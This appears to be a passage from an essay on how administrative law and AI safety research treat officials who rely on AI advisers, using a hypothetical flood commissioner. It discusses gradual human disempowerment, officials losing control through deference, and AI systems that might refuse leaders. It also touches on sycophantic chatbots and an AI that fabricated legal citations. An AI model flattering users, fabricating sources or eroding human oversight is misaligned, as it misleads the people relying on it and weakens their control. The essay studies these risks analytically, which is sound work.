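Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests that courts should examine decisions more closely if AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because once an official depends on a system, information about it becomes essential. The disagreement would matter if the commissioner had asked the vendor whether its system was accurate and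 accepted a one-line assurance. A court using the existing standard might find that sufficient for a minor repair, while a court following Craig might ask whether the assurance was reliable.

Even the existing standard could require her, before she decides to flood forty farms, to find out whether anyone has tested the adviser on past floods and whether the test included rivers like hers. She does not need to understand seepage to ask these questions, and the farmers could challenge her decision if she had not asked. The duty would probably not help people living behind a levee that the adviser rated at 0.9 per cent and never referred to her, because they would not know there was anything to challenge.

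### Deciding under another's dictation

An older rule of administrative law requires the person who holds a power to use it herself. She may take advice, but she must not act under *dictation*, which means treating someone else's view as binding when the law gives her the choice. In a 1970 English case, the housing minister had refused a company permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court set the refusal aside because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

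The commissioner would risk breaking this rule if she promised always to accept the adviser's recommendations. Himmelreich proposes that officials commit in advance to defer to algorithms. Where a statute gives an official discretion, that commitment could therefore be unlawful unless she remained willing to consider exceptional cases. An insurer that refused to cover any departure from the advice would also put pressure on her to accept it every time. Courts developed the rule for human superiors and colleagues, so applying it to software extends it by analogy.

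Australian lawyers have discussed that extension in some detail. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* explains that a public official may do only what the law authorises. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about New South Wales public agencies, considers simple decisions suitable for automation if a plain fact always leads to the same result. Discretionary decisions are harder to automate because Parliament has left the choice to a person. Australian courts have required an "active intellectual process" from officials who exercise such discretion, so a signature alone is not enough.

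A commissioner may still decide from a briefing. In 2024 the High Court of Australia held that an immigration minister could rely on his department's summary of a man's submissions without reading them himself. But a serious omission can make the decision invalid. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had told earlier ministers that a proposed grant of Aboriginal land would affect its uranium deposit. The department's briefing to a new minister left this out, and he approved the grant. The High Court held that he had failed to consider something the law required him to, even though he did not know about it.

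Of these rules, this one comes closest to the commissioner's situation, because her adviser also holds letters that people sent to her predecessors. If its briefing left out a farmer's warning about a gate, a court might set her decision aside. But the mining company could notice the omission because it knew what it had written, whereas nobody outside the flood office would notice if a sensor reading were missing.

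Parliament can also remove the official's discretion. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that the Australian government made mandatory in November 2025 for classifying older people's care needs. Human assessors collect the information but cannot override the result, and the tool placed some people whose health had worsened in a lower category. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill that would require such tools to support professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not yet voted on it. Another bill would let computers make decisions in the national disability insurance scheme that involve discretion or a judgement about the person. If it passed, the new statute would override the old rule.

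Judges and arbitrators face a stricter version of the rule. According to Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a Quebec court set aside the award of an arbitrator who had rejected a health care provider's claim for about $1.2 million. He had used AI to draft his reasons, which cited four decisions that did not exist. The court did not object to using AI for research or administrative help, but held that the arbitrator could not delegate the writing of the decision.

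Human assistants have long written first drafts, so the problem cannot be drafting alone. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* describes a South African arbitration in which the arbitrator's assistant drafted the award from his views and under his direction. The country's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to such help. The commissioner's position would be similar if she told the adviser what she had decided and why before it wrote the order. If the adviser supplies both the decision and the reasons, the order is not evidence that she had reasons of her own.

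### Whether a named human is worth having

All these rules assume that a human can oversee the system if the law gives her enough authority or makes her ask enough questions. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that such policies make things worse, because a human overseer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and then takes the blame for errors she could not have caught. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit this justification for public review.

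The judge in Dane County, whose overrides did more good than harm, had the training to oversee a formula. Green's criticism applies better to the flood region, where residents may accept an AI adviser because a commissioner signs every order, even though she would notice almost none of its mistakes.

A common reply is that a named decision-maker at least gives the affected person someone to challenge. In line with this, the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) tells drafters of federal bills that any provision authorising automated decisions must nominate a natural person as the decision-maker. The Quebec case also supports the reply, because the court could set the award aside on the ground that a particular person had failed to do his own job.

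OQ's experience counts against it. The lender that refused her was a named decision-maker, but it could not have explained the score. Patients could speak to the Australian care assessors, but the assessors had no power to change the result. Having a person to challenge helps only if that person can find out what happened and correct it.

A challenge can also succeed when no human reviewed the case. The NSW Ombudsman describes a man in Western Australia whose debt claim was automatically dismissed by a court's software because he had been inactive for too long. By then it was too late to bring a new claim. The state's Supreme Court restored his case because the rules allowed dismissal only from a list of inactive cases, and the software kept no such list. He won because the rules were public and a higher court could enforce them.

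The Australian drafting rule suggests how to hold a named person accountable without the pretence that Green criticises. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says that legislation will usually also require whoever arranges for the automated system to take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a human could lawfully make, and to report on how it operates. That person is responsible for the system as a whole and does not have to claim that she judged each case.

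The flood region could apply this to routine repairs by naming an official who must test the adviser and publish the results. The commissioner would then sign only the orders she could contribute to, such as those that involve choosing between farmland and houses. A resident whose levee failed could ask the official for the test results and would not have to prove what the commissioner was thinking when she signed.

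## Whether reliance on aligned advisers can add up to a loss of control

An official who has to test a region's adviser must also be able to do without it if it fails. Some researchers fear that many institutions could lose that ability together, even if every adviser is honest and does what it is told. The best-known case for this is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, rather than AI systems taking over suddenly.

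Advice is only one part of their argument, but it follows the same pattern as the rest. They expect that politicians may still ostensibly make the decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, politicians would keep their formal authority but lose most of their real authority. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any human planning it.

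The argument starts from the premise that each principal gains by following an adviser who knows more than she does, which Dessein's model supports when the preference gap is small. Reaching a general loss of control requires three more premises, each of which could be true without the others: competition rewards principals who defer, people lose skills they don't use, and institutions serve people partly because they need them.

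### How fast competition would work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that let AI systems decide, and that states face similar pressure from rival states. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the growth advantage. Suppose companies whose managers defer to AI advice start with 10 per cent of a market and grow by 3 per cent a year, while companies whose managers check the advice grow by 2 per cent. The deferring companies then need about 225 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 10 per cent a year and the others still grow by 2 per cent, they need about 29 years.

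Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a large advantage, such as the speed of AI systems and the ease of copying them, but they do not estimate its size. Managers may also imitate successful rivals long before losing their market to them, which would speed the spread of reliance on AI. The pressure on a flood office is weaker, because a region with a slow commissioner doesn't go out of business. A commissioner would feel the pressure mainly through her budget, her insurer and comparisons with neighbouring regions.

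*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people working alone will compete first with people working alongside AI assistants, rather than with machines alone. If the assisted work costs less, competition will spread it even if it departs from what people value.

### When nobody has a reason to check

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how individually sensible decisions not to check AI output could leave everybody worse off. Users in the model choose among five strategies, from working through the reasoning themselves to accepting the output by default. They switch depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Unnoticed errors therefore don't change users' behaviour, and users who mainly want to get a lot of work done tend to settle on accepting by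 default.

Hila represents the benefit of an approach as P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort, n is the number of people who take the same approach, and r is what each gains from matching the others. When people delegate without checking the results, P eventually falls as n rises, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Let n be a share of all commissioners and let r be 0.2. Checking takes 2 units of effort and gives a quality of 0.95. Accepting without checking takes 1 unit and gives a quality that falls from 0.9 when almost nobody does it to 0.4 when everybody does. The table applies the formula to both approaches.

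| What one commissioner does | If the others check | If the others accept unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| Accepts unchecked | 0.900 | 0.600 |

Accepting is better for her whatever the others do, so they all accept and each get 0.6, although they would each get 0.675 if they all checked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each person's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

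The outcome depends heavily on r. If commissioners gained nothing from matching one another, about 15 per cent of them would keep checking, because unchecked advice would by then be poor enough to make checking worthwhile. Hila describes such a mixed outcome, in which a minority of careful users prevents complete lock-in. Institutions can also change the payoffs. In the example, a penalty slightly above 0.225 for each unchecked decision would make checking the better choice for everyone.

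The model is purely theoretical. Hila assumes the order of payoffs that creates the dilemma and does not derive it from how people behave or how often AI systems err. Hila also assumes that the quality of unchecked advice falls. If advisers improve faster than errors spread, P may never fall, and accepting the advice could be best for everyone.

### Who supplies the knowledge

The next model concerns where an adviser's knowledge comes from. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers simulated a population whose members could either find things out for themselves, which took effort and sometimes failed, or copy somebody else with little effort. Being able to copy left the population no better off on average. Copying works only while enough people are finding things out for themselves. As more people copy, their information becomes out of date, until copying is no more rewarding than learning alone.

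*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn from an AI system while it learned from all of them. At each step, the best behaviour had a 1 per cent chance of changing. People who learned for themselves succeeded about 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for the model's penalty for learning that way. The long-run score for how well the population understood its world was 0.58 both with and without the AI system. The result did not change when copying other people became less reliable or carried a larger penalty, which made the AI system better by comparison.

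Hiding the system whenever people could expect to do better alone did not raise the score either, although it made them use the system much less. The score rose when people looked at the system's answer and, when it was wrong, investigated for themselves. If the system is right 58 per cent of the time and a person 63 per cent, at least one of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But the formula behind this strategy holds only if the person can recognise a wrong answer, which the flood commissioner usually can't.

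Collins and colleagues also tried letting the system investigate the world directly. This improved the population's understanding considerably when the system did it well and with few resources. When the system often reached wrong conclusions, the population's understanding got worse unless people examined its answers critically. A flood adviser with its own gauges can keep learning about water levels without help from people, but it can't use them to learn that the residents of a street have decided not to leave.

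This kind of local knowledge could decline too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 useful facts that only people can supply, and 5 per cent of them become outdated each year. If lock keepers and engineers add 50 new facts a year, the stock stays constant. If they start relying on the adviser and add only 25, about 950 facts will be left after two years and 800 after ten, and the stock will eventually settle at 500. The decline during a commissioner's term would be about 5 per cent, and she would see it only if somebody was counting the facts.

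### Evidence on loss of skill

In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI system cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth. Someone who began with a 63 per cent chance would fall to 37 per cent after five uses. The population then understood its world less well than it would have without the loss of skill, even though people examined the system's answers critically. Its understanding recovered if people could also learn from each other, or if the system was phased out after a while.

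The evidence from real professionals is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

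At that rate, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000, which is a serious loss if the system caused it. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random, and differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall would last. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since run a prospective trial on the question (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*), so the Polish comparison should not be treated as conclusive.

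AI assistance may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees taught with and without a detection system, and found better later results among those who had used it. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain this. Beginners could still plausibly learn well from a system that shows them what to look for, but experts using the same system may stop looking for themselves.

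Skills can also disappear because nobody acquires them. People and firms can stop paying for training in work they expect AI systems to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." A flood region could lose its engineers this way before the adviser was good enough to replace them. The commissioner has no engineering skill herself, but she depends on being able to hire someone who does.

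### Whether institutions need people

The third premise has the least to do with advice. Kulveit and colleagues say that governments look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and that this dependence may matter more than elections. Suppose a government collects 30 cents in tax from each extra euro of output. If a euro spent on schools raises output by €4, the government gets back €1.20, so even a selfish ruler would pay for schools. If AI systems do most of the work and the same euro raises output by only €2, the government gets back 60 cents. The ruler would then pay for schools only if he cared about the pupils or their parents could force him to.

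Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but it is about how governments are funded, and following an AI system's recommendations does not by itself stop a government from needing taxpayers. The flood commissioner can defer to the AI system on every levee and still need residents to obey an evacuation order. This premise holds only if AI systems replace human work across most of the economy, which is still a forecast.

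If reliance on aligned advisers did lead to a loss of control, some people could lose far more influence than others. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. He thinks a small number of officials, executives and owners would probably end up with most of the power. He guesses that either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI is ten times as likely as all humans losing power to well-aligned systems.

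### Would honest advisers give a warning?

Davidson doubts that powerful people would fail to notice they were losing power. If their AI advisers are truthful, they can ask whether what they are doing will lead them to lose it, and act on the answer. He thinks they could coordinate fairly easily because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

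In the commissioners' dilemma, an honest adviser would warn each commissioner that they would all be better off if they all checked. It would also tell her that she will get 0.475 if she checks alone and 0.6 if she doesn't, so the warning gives her no reason to check alone. She needs an agreement with the others and some way of enforcing it, which is why giving each person an aligned adviser does not solve a collective problem.

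Repeated dealings can enforce an agreement to keep checking. Suppose two neighbouring regions face the payoffs in the table, and each commissioner keeps checking only as long as the other does. A commissioner who stops gains 0.225 now and loses 0.075 in every later round, so she will keep checking if she values each round at least three quarters as much as the one before. This supports Davidson's optimism about a few leaders who expect to stay in power. But a commissioner with a fixed two-year term has no later rounds to consider in her second year, so she would stop checking then. Her neighbour could foresee that and would have little reason to cooperate in her first year.

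Some of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Davidson in the comments below his post. One agreed that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Another pointed out that the parties to an agreement must also divide the gains, and may not agree on a fair division. A leader might also knowingly accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then hands his domain to an AI system.

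Davidson himself gives another reason for doubt. If customers prefer flattery to unwelcome truths, vendors may stop selling truthful systems, and eventually even their own staff may lack access to one. He does not think this is very likely, because AI systems have to be accurate wherever somebody can check them. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful, which is some reason for optimism.

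### Would people give up power they hold?

A related objection is that people who hold power seldom give it away. Shareholders, presidents and chief executives have a selfish reason to reject arrangements that would leave them powerless, and they can do so without coordinating with anyone. A co-author replied that formal power does not guarantee real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money.

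Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The example shows that a title can survive long after the power has gone, but it is poor evidence that the holder will fail to notice or resist the loss. Term-limited American legislatures fit the argument somewhat better, since they made smaller changes to governors' budgets without anyone forcing them to, although voters, not the legislators, had imposed the limits.

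The disagreement is partly about whom a government's AI systems would serve. The same co-author expects them to be aligned with the institution rather than its head, so they might refuse a president who asked them to protect his own position. If they did obey him personally, he would keep his power, but the country would be closer to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials in charge would not notice the risk of refusal and change the systems' goals. Officials could do that only if they understood the systems well enough to specify the change, or had an adviser they trusted to do it for them.

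### Telling reliance from dependence

Davidson's most basic objection is that following good advice may increase people's control. An aligned adviser that is more competent than the commissioner gets her more of what she wants, and he thinks refusing to hand over decisions to such a system could be a grave mistake. He also expects problems to develop slowly enough for people to respond. On this view, the commissioner has not lost control as long as she could stop following the advice.

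*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar line. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Ordinary delegation leaves those means in place, but they can disappear while the adviser is working well and nobody has a reason to use them.

Whether a principal can realistically stop relying on an adviser depends on the cost of stopping and how long she would benefit. Suppose a vendor's update makes the flood adviser worse, and the region loses 3 units a year as a result. Replacing the adviser would have cost 2 units at the start, but the cost has risen by 1 unit a year as engineers left. A commissioner with two years left in office would prevent 6 units of losses by replacing it, so she will do it only if the region has used the adviser for less than four years. A region that plans twenty years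 ahead would prevent 60 and should be willing to replace it for decades. Short tenure can therefore make a region dependent in practice long before replacement becomes too expensive for the region.

Withdrawing the adviser at intervals, on quiet days, and having the staff plan repairs without it would test whether people can still stop relying on it better than counting how often they use AI advice. The staff will almost certainly do worse without the adviser, which shows only that it is useful. If they do worse in each successive drill, or take longer each time to get back to their old standard, the region is becoming dependent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the complexity of legislation, but both could rise whether or not people were still able to stop.

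The drills have to continue for as long as the region uses the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning it, and that its own answers influence how quickly that happens. So even if a test at launch finds that no single answer could do much harm, the amount of harm an answer could do will change as the region uses the adviser.

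Drills in one region would also miss dependence shared across regions. A commissioner who wanted to stop using the adviser could hire an engineer from another region, but only if other regions still employed engineers. If every region had stopped training engineers, each might still believe it could go back to human advice, because none had tried at the same time as the others. To detect this, somebody would have to count the engineers who can still plan a repair unaided, those among them who are close to retirement, and the students learning to replace them.
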